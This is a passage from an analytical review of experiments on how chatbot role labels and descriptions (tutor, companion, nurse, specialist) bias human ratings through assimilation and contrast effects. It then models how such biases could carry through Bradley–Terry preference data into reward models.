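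The experiment only weakly supports the idea that a description changes beliefs, which then change ratings. At the end, 12 of the 23 people who had read about a mind chose a description of Jackie with minded qualities, such as warmth and empathy, compared with 6 of the 23 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Banks and Li also compared participants' ratings of AI's mental capacities before the chat with their ratings of Jackie's afterwards. The changes went in the expected direction but did not differ significantly between the groups. The description participants read may have affected the connection ratings in some other way, for example by making a warm reply seem more appropriate.

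Participants' existing beliefs also predicted their ratings. Those who already thought AI could feel saw more potential for connection with Jackie, and those who already thought it could plan and reason saw more potential for being inspired or improved. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' point that the capacities that matter depend on what people want from the chatbot, but it is another correlation from a small sample. Comparing the two descriptions also doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because every participant had a different conversation. Someone who expects the chatbot to have a mind may ask more personal questions and get warmer replies.

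None of these participants were working as preference annotators. Chen and colleagues' second study excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week, which made its sample very unlike an annotation workforce. Experienced annotators probably hold firmer beliefs, so a short description may change them less.

Using a chatbot may change these beliefs, but the evidence is limited. In Chen and colleagues' second study, working through Theta's answers before rating the capacities weakened some of the videos' effects, specifically on cognitive ratings among people who had watched the tool or companion video. Theta's many errors and contradictions may have caused this, so a better chatbot might not have had the same effect. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants who had already received 40 rounds of advice rated ChatGPT's intelligence about the same as those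 who had not (60 against 58 out of 100). Perhaps use weakens a belief formed from a video minutes earlier more easily than one a person already held. None of the three experiments tracked beliefs beyond a single session.

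## Why the same label can raise or lower a helpfulness rating

A rater who believes that a chatbot is very capable might give its answer the benefit of the doubt and rate it higher. This is called assimilation, because the rating moves towards the expectation that the label set. The rater might instead expect more of the answer and mark it down, an effect known as contrast. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) traces both ideas to a 1958 paper on how reference points shift people's judgements.

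### One formula for both

A simple model has room for both effects:

rating = Q + a × E − c × (E − Q)

Q is the quality the rater experiences, and E is the quality the label led them to expect. The number a is the strength of assimilation, and c is the strength of contrast. If both are zero, the rater ignores the label and the rating is Q.

Take the chatbot's reply to the child who added 3/4 and 1/8. Suppose that raters experience it as a 4 out of 7, and that for a maths question they expect a 6 from a "study tutor" and a 2 from a "companion". With a = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the tutor's rating is 4 + 0.3 × 6 − 0.1 × (6 − 4) = 5.6. Other values of a and c give other results:

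| a | c | Labelled "study tutor" | Labelled "companion" | Label effect |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 | −0.8 |

Collecting the terms gives rating = (1 + c)Q + (a − c)E, so the label effect is (a − c) times the difference between the two expectations. The label with the higher expectation gets the higher rating if a is larger than c, and the lower rating if c is larger. An experiment that changes only the label can measure a − c, but not a or c separately. If the label has no measured effect, raters may be ignoring it, or two opposite effects may be cancelling out.

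The formula also gives another explanation for the invented example in which raters gave the reply a 4 as a tutor's and a 6 as a companion's. With the expectations above, a − c = −0.5 would produce that gap even if the tutor group had noticed nothing about the child's needs.

When raters compare two answers with the same label, the E term cancels, leaving a difference of (1 + c)(Q_A − Q_B), which has the same sign whatever the label. Almost all experiments on assimilation and contrast use absolute ratings, often of a whole chatbot, so the effects they report may be much smaller in pairwise preference data.

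### When ratings follow the label

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known chatbot experiment on assimilation. Its 310 participants talked to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, one group read that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. About half talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

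People accepted the kind description more readily than the hostile one. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the caring group believed what they had read, compared with 79% of the neutral group and 44% of the manipulative group. The 160 people who talked to GPT-3 gave these average ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Statement about the chatbot | Told "caring" | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" |
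|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Effective in giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Generally helpful | 4.96 | 4.24 | 4.50 |

The groups differed reliably on the first three statements but not on general helpfulness (p = 0.13), the closest of the four to what preference annotators judge. Labels may still affect helpfulness ratings. The caring group's lead over the neutral group was larger for helpfulness (0.72) than for trust (0.54), but with about 53 people in each group, the helpfulness lead is uncertain by roughly 0.7 either way. The manipulative label lowered trust but not helpfulness, perhaps because people can find advice useful while doubting the adviser's motives.

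Pataranutaporn and colleagues also compared participants by what they believed after the conversation and found much wider gaps. People who had concluded that the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative rated its trustworthiness at 2.38, and those who had concluded that it was caring rated it at 5.17. These figures are weaker evidence of a label effect, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random but not the conclusions. Someone who got several poor replies might have concluded from them that the chatbot was manipulative.

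With ELIZA, the description made no reliable difference to any rating of the chatbot. Nearly everyone thought it was useless, and average helpfulness was between 1.33 and 1.43 in all three groups. Expectations probably have little influence when the failure is so obvious. People who had read that ELIZA cared about them reported more frustration (14.4 out of 20) than those who had read that it was manipulative (11.4). This hints at a contrast effect, but it was one of more than twenty measures and may be a fluke.

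The descriptions may also have changed the conversations. A language model responds to what the user writes, so a suspicious user who writes curtly may get cooler replies, which seem to confirm the suspicion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues scored the sentiment of each message on a scale from −1 to 1 and found this pattern among people who came to see the GPT-3 chatbot as manipulative. The users' messages became more negative by about 0.002 per message, or 0.1 over 50 messages, and the chatbot's replies also became more negative. The evidence that warmth builds in the same way is weaker. Among people who saw the chatbot as caring, its replies became slightly more positive, but this was clear on only one of two sentiment measures, and the users' own messages didn't become more positive.

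The gaps in the table may therefore partly reflect differences between the conversations, as with Banks and Li's companion Jackie. The same could happen when annotators write their own prompts, as they did for Anthropic's early datasets and for *Project Omni*, but it can't when they only read finished answers.

Television research avoids this problem because a news story doesn't change in response to the viewer. Leshner, Reeves and Nass (1998), in *Switching channels*, showed people identical news stories and told them the stories came from either specialist news channels or general ones. Viewers rated the news more highly when they thought it came from a specialist. In an earlier experiment, the label was on the television set. According to Dourish's review of Reeves and Nass's book *The Media Equation*, viewers of a "news television" found the news more informative and objective than people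 who saw the same segments on a "news and entertainment television". Viewers likewise found entertainment more relaxing and enjoyable on an "entertainment television".

Dourish objects that these viewers may have been using what they knew about American broadcasting, where a dedicated news programme may well be more objective than a general network. This is a fair objection to calling the viewers irrational, but their general knowledge of the source still raised their ratings of content that was no better, as happened with the chatbot labelled "nurse".

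Specialist labels can also affect opinions of things they don't describe, through a halo effect in which an impression of one quality influences judgements of others. For *Heuristic Versus Systematic Processing of Specialist Versus Generalist Sources in Online Media* (2010), Koh and Sundar had 140 people shop for wine online with a web agent's help. People trusted the agent, the website and the product descriptions more when the agent was a specialist than when it was a generalist. But specialist labels don't always increase trust. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports that calling a chatbot an "AI nurse" did not make people trust it more than ChatGPT.

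A chatbot's answers can also create a halo effect. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers varied a language model's warmth and competence. Raising its competence from minimal to medium increased ratings of its warmth by 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 points when they raised its warmth by the same step. If raters don't separate these qualities when they judge a model's behaviour, a label that suggests only competence might also make its answers seem warmer.

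### When ratings move against the label

Khadpe and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a travel-planning chatbot that was secretly a person. They hired five customer-support professionals to play the chatbot, gave them a database of flights and hotels, and told them to reply in a neutral tone. Before planning a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, each participant read either no description of the bot or that it was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. Other people had rated the toddler and the teenager as low in competence, and the toddler and the professional as high in warmth.

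The operators did not know which description a participant had read, and the researchers assigned a new one at random for each conversation, so the operators could not tailor their work to the label. The researchers also dropped 13 participants who suspected that the bot was human. Their main results, on scales from 1 to 5, were:

| Measure | Low-competence labels | High-competence labels |
|---|---:|---:|
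| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The labels that lowered expectations raised every rating given after use. A difference of 0.69 in expectations became a difference of −0.44 in usability ratings, so a − c in the formula is about −0.64.

Khadpe and colleagues say this is partly because people are less forgiving when a supposedly competent system makes mistakes. Their usability ratings suggest a milder effect. Even the high-competence group rated the bot higher after use than they had expected to (3.58 versus 3.10), so on average these participants were pleasantly surprised, though much less so than the low-competence group.

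Warmth labels had a different effect. High-warmth labels raised expected warmth from 2.71 to 3.53, but after use the two groups' warmth ratings were close (3.50 and 3.64) and did not differ reliably, so a − c is about 0.17 and could be zero. High-warmth labels increased people's desire to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85), and people who had read them wrote more and stayed about four minutes longer. Before use, competence labels did not change expected warmth and warmth labels did not change expected usability, so there was no sign of a halo between the two qualities.

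A second experiment, with 120 new participants, suggests that the contrast effect depends heavily on one unusual label. Khadpe and colleagues used five descriptions of increasing competence and again asked people whether they intended to keep using the bot. The average was 4.42 for "toddler", 3.55 for "young student", 3.45 for "recent graduate" and 3.35 for "trained professional". "Toddler" differed reliably from those three, and no other labels differed reliably from each other. With only 20 people per label, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the results don't fit the formula's straight line well. The labels that real raters see, such as "assistant" or "tutor", are also much closer to the student and the professional than to the toddler.

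People who had read only a description of the chatbot strongly preferred high-competence labels. In a third experiment, 80 people who had not used the chatbot rated how likely they were to try it, and their ratings averaged 2.95 for high-competence labels and 1.50 for low-competence ones. The contrast effect therefore requires some experience of the chatbot.

### Tests with newer language models

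In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with real models. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first read a web page about their model, which sometimes misidentified it as a stronger or weaker one from the same family. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 could be told it was GPT-5. They then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases from sets of letters.

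Before use, people who had read an inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read a deflated one rated it at 4.79. Over the session, the first group's ratings fell and the second group's rose, but the gap didn't close completely. Morabito and colleagues tested the gap before use and the size of the changes, but not the remaining gap, so it is uncertain how much assimilation survived. The design makes assimilation harder to detect, because only a weaker model can be oversold. People with inflated expectations were therefore using worse models on average, yet they still gave higher ratings at the end.

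The same participants also showed something like contrast. After the task of inventing funny phrases, they said whether the model had fallen short of their expectations (1), met them (2) or exceeded them (3). The average was 2.37 with a deflated description and 2.06 with an inflated one. Part of this difference may reflect the quality of the models, since participants given deflated descriptions had better models, and better models did better on this task.

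Changes in people's impressions were associated with whether the model had met their expectations (a standardized coefficient of about 0.5) but not with the quality of the work they produced (−0.01 and 0.11 on the two impression scales). Morabito and colleagues conclude that ratings reflect expectations at least as much as the model, and they apply this to the preference data behind public leaderboards. The first claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because GPT-5 scored the quality of the work and its scores correlated only modestly with those of human judges (0.30). That would make any true link between quality and impressions look weaker. As for leaderboards, nobody in the experiment compared two answers, and descriptions that flatter one model over another can't bias a vote if the voter doesn't know which model is which.

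Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, come closer to testing how people rate identical answers. In two experiments with a combined sample of 1,260, they used short statements to raise or lower expectations of equally good suggestions. Higher expectations led to more favourable ratings (assimilation), and judgements were more distorted the more performance differed from expectation.

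### What might decide the direction

Specialist news channels, inflated model descriptions and Sun and colleagues' statements all raised expectations of competence or quality, and ratings rose too. These results do not fit one explanation for the opposite effects, that promises of warmth raise ratings and promises of competence lower them, although the results for the caring mental-health chatbot and the travel bot do.

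People may also rely on the label when they can't check the answer. Few people can tell whether advice about stress is sound or a news story is objective, but travellers can see whether a hotel meets their requirements. Morabito and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, because their descriptions affected behaviour and expectations most when participants invented funny phrases, a task with no correct answer. But every participant did that task last, so the effect may have grown with time. Being able to check an answer would also better explain why a label loses its influence, as happened with ELIZA, than why ratings would move in the opposite direction.

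The size of the mismatch between the label and the truth seems to explain that reversal better. A competent human presented as a toddler is a big surprise, and in Khadpe and colleagues' second experiment only the toddler label had a large effect. GPT-4 presented as GPT-5 is a small surprise, and users may not notice the difference at all. If this is right, raters move their ratings towards a believable label and away from one that the answer plainly contradicts. This is a guess that fits most of the results, because no experiment here varied both how far the label was from the truth and how easily people could check the answers.

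The length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the difference. The travel conversations lasted 15 to 20 minutes and produced contrast, while the mental-health conversations lasted about 30 minutes and produced assimilation. But within a single experiment, having people use the models did bring the ratings of oversold and undersold models closer together.

The wording of the question also matters. "Did it meet your expectations?" prompts raters to compare the chatbot with its label, which encourages contrast, while "How intelligent is it?" lets them repeat what they have read. Khadpe and colleagues avoided asking directly about expectations for this reason and still found contrast. Annotation questions about helpfulness are usually of the second kind, but instructing raters to judge an answer by what a good tutor would do reintroduces the comparison.

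Paid annotators differ from all these participants in experience, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), frequent ChatGPT users were more likely than others to say a chatbot's responses met or exceeded their expectations. If experience makes expectations more accurate, annotators should be surprised less often and show less contrast. But Morabito and colleagues found that their descriptions affected frequent chatbot users about as much as everyone else.

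Opinions of a chatbot can also drift without any label. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's competence an average of 0.14 points higher with each session, although they did not find its responses any more appropriate. An annotator may therefore expect more of the same chatbot in their third month than in their first week. A developer who changes the role label partway through a project could mistake that drift for an effect of the new label.

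## What professional titles do to ratings of identical advice

Researchers have tested job titles most directly on health advice, which most readers can't check. Many of these experiments compare a human professional with an AI. A developer choosing a role label needs experiments that compare two titles for the same AI, where the effects are smaller and less consistent.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

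Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) made both comparisons in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, the study behind PsyPost's report on AI nurses. They had 1,502 American adults read three short conversations in which someone asked for health advice. For one group, the adviser was "Nurse Dobson", a registered nurse answering through a patient portal. For another, it was an "AI nurse", a custom system trained on medical data. For the rest, it was ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose AI not built for clinical use. The conversations were about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and freezing one's eggs to have children later.

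| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should follow it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The first two rows cover the cholesterol and chest conversations. The human nurse scored 0.40 points higher than the AI nurse on credibility, about a third of a standard deviation. The gap in competence was larger, at 0.58 standard deviations, so the title changed people's opinion of the adviser more than their opinion of the advice, which is what preference annotators judge.

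The "AI nurse" and ChatGPT labels did not differ reliably on any of these measures. Given the uncertainty in the averages, the "AI nurse" label might have lowered the advice's credibility by as much as 0.22 points compared with the ChatGPT label, but it probably didn't raise it by more than 0.06.

Landrum and colleagues also varied the advice itself in the conversations about cholesterol and chest discomfort. Half the participants read advice most people would expect, such as cutting down on saturated fat. The other half read advice the researchers considered accurate but surprising, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates. The expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the surprising advice 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AIs. The gap was wider for chest discomfort (0.48) than for cholesterol (0.20).

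Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source. This holds for ratings of whether the patient should follow the advice, where the message made a difference of 0.28 points and the human nurse's advantage was about 0.15 points. But message and source affected credibility ratings about equally.

Other experiments have found effects of a similar size for human and AI labels. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people saw the same answers to questions about topics such as giving up smoking and acid reflux, attributed to a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. The physician label raised ratings of reliability and empathy by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations compared with either of the other labels, but did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand. A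 title may therefore matter less to an annotator scoring clarity than to one scoring trustworthiness. The text can also matter more than the label. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), trust was 3.80 with a human label and 3.67 with an AI label, but 3.62 for text written by people and 3.85 for text written by an AI.

### Opposite effects in different raters

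Some participants may have responded to the title even though average ratings did not differ between "AI nurse" and "ChatGPT". Landrum and colleagues measured medical skepticism by asking participants how far they agreed with four statements, including "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More skeptical participants tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but skepticism had no reliable relationship with ratings of ChatGPT's competence (−0.04).

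The researchers' regression model turns this into a label effect that varies from person to person:

competence of AI nurse − competence of ChatGPT = −0.04 + 0.21s

Here s is a person's skepticism, measured in standard deviations above the average, and the result is in standard deviations of the competence rating. The title makes almost no difference (−0.04) for a person of average skepticism. The AI nurse has an advantage of 0.17 among people one standard deviation more skeptical than average and a disadvantage of 0.25 among those one standard deviation less skeptical. A sample with equal numbers of these two groups would show an average effect close to zero.

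Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appeals to skeptics because it seems to have medical expertise without belonging to the medical establishment. A human nurse belongs to that establishment, and ChatGPT has no obvious medical training. This is a reasonable guess, but the analysis was exploratory and the correlation is weak (0.18, or about 3% of the variation in ratings). The ratings were also of the source's competence, not the credibility of the advice. According to the paper's abstract, skeptics thought the human nurse less competent, but that correlation (−0.08) could be due to chance.

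Other traits may also change how people respond to a label. When Reis and colleagues told participants that an AI had written the advice, those with more favourable attitudes to AI gave higher ratings. Age may matter too. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, cite a 2022 study by Nißen and colleagues in which younger people formed stronger bonds with expert-like health agents, while older people responded better to peer-like agents.

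Annotators use AI far more than most people, but little evidence suggests that this would change the effect of a title. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of generative AI rated all three sources as more competent, but experience did not reliably change the differences between the sources.

Skepticism could still matter in a small annotation team, such as the about 20 crowdworkers who at one stage produced most of Anthropic's early preference data. A group that small could easily lean towards skepticism or away from it, and a title that had no average effect on 1,502 survey participants could then shift most of the team's ratings in the same direction.

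### Changing the title without changing the words

Biro, Linder and Neyens (2023) came closest to testing a title on its own in *The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona*. They had 71 university students spend up to 15 minutes learning about blood pressure from a chatbot called "Dr Sarah", "Nurse Sarah" or "Nursing Student Sarah". An experimenter in another room secretly chose the replies from a prepared list. Each version of Sarah used technical language with some students and plain language with others, but the information was the same. The three personas differed only in their title, which appeared with every reply.

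Students rated the chatbot as less usable when it was presented as a nursing student than when it was presented as a nurse (p = 0.02). Biro and colleagues analysed squared scores. Converted back, their estimates for a female graduate student who received plain answers are about 6.3 out of 7 for the nurse, 6.0 for the doctor and 5.9 for the nursing student. Ratings therefore didn't rise consistently with the qualification, though the gap between the doctor and the nurse could be due to chance (p = 0.10). With only about 24 students per title and several outcomes tested, the nursing student's lower score could also be due to chance.

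The title had no detectable effect on trust or on how much the students learned. The trust result is weak evidence, because only nine of the 71 students did not trust the chatbot, too few to show a difference between three titles. Many students may also have paid little attention to the title. Only four greeted Sarah or used her name at the start, and some typed their questions as if into a search engine. Technical language did affect learning. Students who received it had 2.7 times the odds of improving by at least four questions on a knowledge test.

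A trial of a breast-cancer screening chatbot had many more participants, but its personas differed in more than their titles. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) showed 494 Black women in the United States an animation of the chatbot's opening messages. Four groups saw "Ebony", presented as either a primary care doctor or a breast cancer survivor, with either a direct or a polite style. A control group saw similar information from a chatbot with no name, picture or first-person language.

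Average trust in the five groups ranged from 3.54 to 3.73 out of 5, and intention to use the chatbot ranged from 3.36 to 3.84. Neither measure differed reliably across the groups (p = 0.29 and p = 0.07). Langevin and colleagues favour the polite doctor, which scored highest on both measures and beat the control group in separate tests (both p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because the best of several groups will often look good by chance. The control also lacked a name and a picture, so its lower scores can't be attributed to the missing title.

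Comparing the doctor with the survivor is fairer because both had a name and a picture. Trust was almost the same for the two (3.71 and 3.68), but intention to use the chatbot was higher for the doctor (3.72 against 3.48), a gap of 0.24, give or take about 0.23. The survivor also told users that a mammogram had saved her life, which several participants found unsettling or untrustworthy coming from a chatbot. One wrote, "She is just a chatbot." Her lower score may therefore be a reaction to that claim rather than to the survivor label. Eleven participants in the doctor groups called the name "Ebony" stereotypical, patronising or otherwise offensive, compared with five in the survivor groups, so the effect of a title may depend on the name that follows it.

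Jin and Eastin (2025) found in *Towards more trusted virtual physicians* that people credited a health chatbot with more expertise when its design resembled a doctor or an ordinary chatbot than when it resembled a layperson. Together with Biro and colleagues' result for a nursing student persona, this suggests that an unqualified persona may lower ratings of a health chatbot. That would be assimilation, the opposite of what happened when Khadpe and colleagues described their travel bot as like a toddler. Neither health study shows that a prestigious title raises ratings above those of a plain chatbot.

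### Why "AI nurse" made no difference

One explanation Landrum and colleagues give is that each participant saw only one source, so nobody had to decide whether an AI nurse should know more about health than ChatGPT, and the difference in their descriptions may have gone unnoticed. This is plausible, but a specialist label can still have an effect when people see only one source. In *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), each of the 491 participants also saw one source, either "DocAI", which specialised in medical consultation, or "ChatAI", which was for general use. People who read about DocAI had a better opinion of using it, were more willing to do so and thought it less risky.

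The two experiments differ in ways that might explain the results. Liu and Zhang's participants read a message about the benefits or risks of AI, a description of the system and a report of what earlier users thought of it, but they never saw an answer. With no advice to judge, they had to rely more on the label, like the people who had only read about Khadpe and colleagues' travel bot. Even so, the specialist label reliably improved attitudes only among people who had read both about AI's risks and about earlier users who were pleasantly surprised. It raised that group's scores by 1.21 points out of 7.

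Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's reputation may have made up for its lack of specialisation, while participants knew nothing about the AI nurse beyond its description. Liu and Zhang's results fit that explanation, since both of their systems had invented names and therefore no reputation. If the explanation is right, "AI nurse" might still raise ratings when the alternative is an unfamiliar chatbot.

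Landrum and colleagues also propose that people already think general chatbots are competent in most subjects, including health. Participants did rate ChatGPT's competence above the middle of the scale, but they rated the human nurse 0.72 points higher, so a convincing medical title could still have raised ChatGPT's score.

People may also respond mainly to the word "AI" and pay little attention to the kind of AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the physician used AI, and whether the AI was for administration, diagnosis or treatment made no reliable difference. SciComm Bites describes a German experiment in which arguments from "medical experts" scored highest, while those from experts working with AI scored about as low as those from ChatGPT. Reis and colleagues likewise found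 that adding a physician to the AI label did not improve ratings. If this explanation is right, titles such as "nurse" and "tutor" will have little effect on raters who already know they are judging a chatbot, as preference annotators do.

### From separate scores to side-by-side choices

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two answers. If both answers had the same title, the title would matter only if it changed the gap between their ratings. In Landrum and colleagues' data, the gap in credibility between expected and surprising advice was about the same for all three sources (p = 0.45 for a difference), as was the gap in whether the patient should follow the advice (p = 0.94). These results suggest that a rater choosing between those two pieces of advice would probably make the same choice whether both came from an "AI nurse" or from ChatGPT.

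This is only one kind of difference between answers. A title could still change which answer raters choose when the answers differ in something raters expect of the role, such as a calm tone from a nurse.

When two answers have different titles, a title's effect on separate scores can carry over directly to a comparison between them. Suppose one person scores an answer attributed to the human nurse and another scores the same answer attributed to the AI nurse. If scores are normally distributed and the averages differ by a third of a standard deviation, the human nurse's answer would get the higher score about 59% of the time, ignoring ties. The AI nurse's answer would score higher than ChatGPT's about 48% of the time.

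The results could be quite different if each rater saw both answers together. Differences in how harshly people score would no longer blur the comparison, so even a slight preference for one title could decide the choice between two equally good answers. Seeing "AI nurse" next to "ChatGPT" might also make the rater wonder which should know more about health. If Landrum and colleagues are right that separate ratings hid this difference, a title with no effect on single scores could still affect side-by-side choices. But a rater who notices that the two texts are nearly identical may call it a tie.

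The published effects also come from people who noticed the label. Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not identify the source, and Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people from their second experiment for the same reason. An annotator who has seen the same title above several hundred answers may no longer read it.

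## How label effects enter reward models

A biased rating changes a chatbot only if the reward model learns from it. No published study appears to trace the effect of a role label from human raters to a trained reward model, so tracing it means combining separate results. Some steps follow algebraically from the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers have measured others, but with cues other than role labels, such as the wording of the question that raters answer or a sentence added to an answer.

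### When a shift cancels

Suppose a rater with no label on the screen would value two answers at r_A and r_B, and that a label adds s_A to one and s_B to the other. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) + (s_A − s_B))

If both answers carry the label "companion" and it adds the same amount to each, s_A − s_B is zero. Raters then choose A as often as they would without the label, whether it adds half a point or three. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the general point that comparisons determine a reward only up to an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Landrum and colleagues' credibility ratings for health advice fit this pattern.

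If the two answers carry different labels, the difference between the labels' shifts remains. For example, if "nurse" adds 0.5 more than "companion", raters choose the nurse's answer over an equally good companion's answer 62% of the time instead of 50%. The same shift matters less when one answer is clearly better. If the better answer would have won 90% of the time, the favoured label raises that to 94%. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise expect people to have stable preferences when two answers clearly differ in quality, so label effects should be easiest to find in close comparisons.

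The effect of those extra wins on a reward model depends on how the labels were distributed. If the developer assigned them at random, no feature of the text would correlate with "nurse", and the shifts would mostly average out. For two answers with a true gap of 1, raters would choose the better one 82% of the time when it had the favoured label and 62% when the other answer had it. The average is 72%, so the model would learn a gap of 0.94, close to the true one. But if every "nurse" answer is also formal, the model can learn the 0.5 shift as a reward for formality.

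A label can also change how much raters care about particular qualities. Suppose they value an answer by adding up its correctness and its warmth, each multiplied by a weight. The gap between two answers is then

(weight of correctness) × (difference in correctness) + (weight of warmth) × (difference in warmth)

A label that changes how much raters weigh particular qualities can change the gap between two answers' scores even when both answers carry it, because it multiplies the difference between them instead of adding the same amount to each. In Chen and colleagues' second study, the machine video may have made consistency count for more in people's judgements, which is a hint that this can happen. But the video was about language models in general, and the participants weren't choosing between answers.

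Absolute ratings aren't subtracted from one another, so a shift shared by every answer stays in the data. If a label adds half a point to every answer on a scale from 1 to 7, a model trained to predict those scores has to predict the extra half point too. This is harmless if all the answers to a prompt had the same label and the model learns to associate the half point with the prompt, because every possible reply then gains equally, but it does harm if the model associates the half point with some feature of the answers. Converting separate scores into pairs doesn't remove the problem. If one answer scored 5 when labeled as a nurse's and another scored 4.8 when labeled as a companion's, the developer would record a win for the first that may be due only to the label.

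### Two roles in one dataset

The change in weights is the hardest of these effects to remove, since giving both answers the same label doesn't help. Imagine that someone whose flight was cancelled asks a chatbot whether the airline owes them a refund. Answer A is correct but cool, and answer B is warm but wrong. Each has one of the two qualities in full (1) and none of the other (0). With invented weights for two labels, the results are:

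| Label on both answers | Weight of correctness | Weight of warmth | Gap, A minus B | Raters who choose A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Assistant" | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| "Companion" | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Half of each, role not recorded | – | – | 0.28 | 57% |

A reward model that doesn't receive the role can fit only the pooled result, in which A won 57% of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.28 in A's favor, which is much too small for the assistant and has the wrong sign for the companion, whose raters slightly preferred B. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.28 more precise.

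The pooled gap also depends on how much data each role contributes. If more than 79% of the comparisons came from the companion role, the reward model would favour B. An assistant trained on it would then learn to give warm, wrong answers about refunds, even if the assistant's raters had not changed their preferences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often an answer beats the alternatives, averaged across contexts. This ranking can differ from one based on the answers' average value to people. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income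 students. Information about the grant therefore loses most comparisons, even though it is very valuable to the few users who need it.

The same could happen to a demanding role with little data. If one comparison in ten came from a nurse chatbot, a mild preference for brevity in the other nine could outweigh its raters' strong insistence on correct doses. Fitting absolute scores by least squares avoids this problem because it recovers the average value, although the scores still include the label's shift. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone when the context is hidden.

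Having more raters doesn't solve the problem if the label affects them all in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the same averaging formula for stressed or distressed raters. Effects that differ randomly from rater to rater shrink as the dataset grows, but persistent effects in one direction remain. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and plans a test, but reports no measurements. A role label fits the formula at least as well as stress does, since a developer may show it to every rater. The label is also much easier to record than stress.

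### Are the companion's weights a bias?

The companion's raters gave warmth more weight than the assistant's raters did (0.8 instead of 0.2) and correctness less (0.6 instead of 1.0). The extra weight on warmth could well suit the role, since someone who tells a companion about a cancelled flight may mainly want sympathy.

The lower weight on correctness is harder to defend. The airline's rules are the same whichever chatbot explains them, and a person who wants consoling is still worse off for expecting money that won't arrive. But some companion users may be venting with no plan to make a claim, and a rater who thinks of them could reasonably give less weight to getting the rules right.

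Telling both groups the user's need would help separate these explanations. Suppose both are told that the person has to decide tonight whether to file a claim. Suppose also that the assistant's weights then stay the same, while the companion's become 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for warmth. The companion's gap is now 0.5, and the difference between the two roles' gaps has fallen from 1.0 to 0.3. Guesses about what the user needed therefore accounted for 0.7 of the original difference, and the remaining 0.3 is bias.

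If the difference in ratings comes entirely from role fit, developers should give each role its own reward rather than pool the data. If it comes entirely from bias, separate rewards would preserve the companion raters' error, while pooling would at least dilute it.

### From raters' instructions to a learned reward

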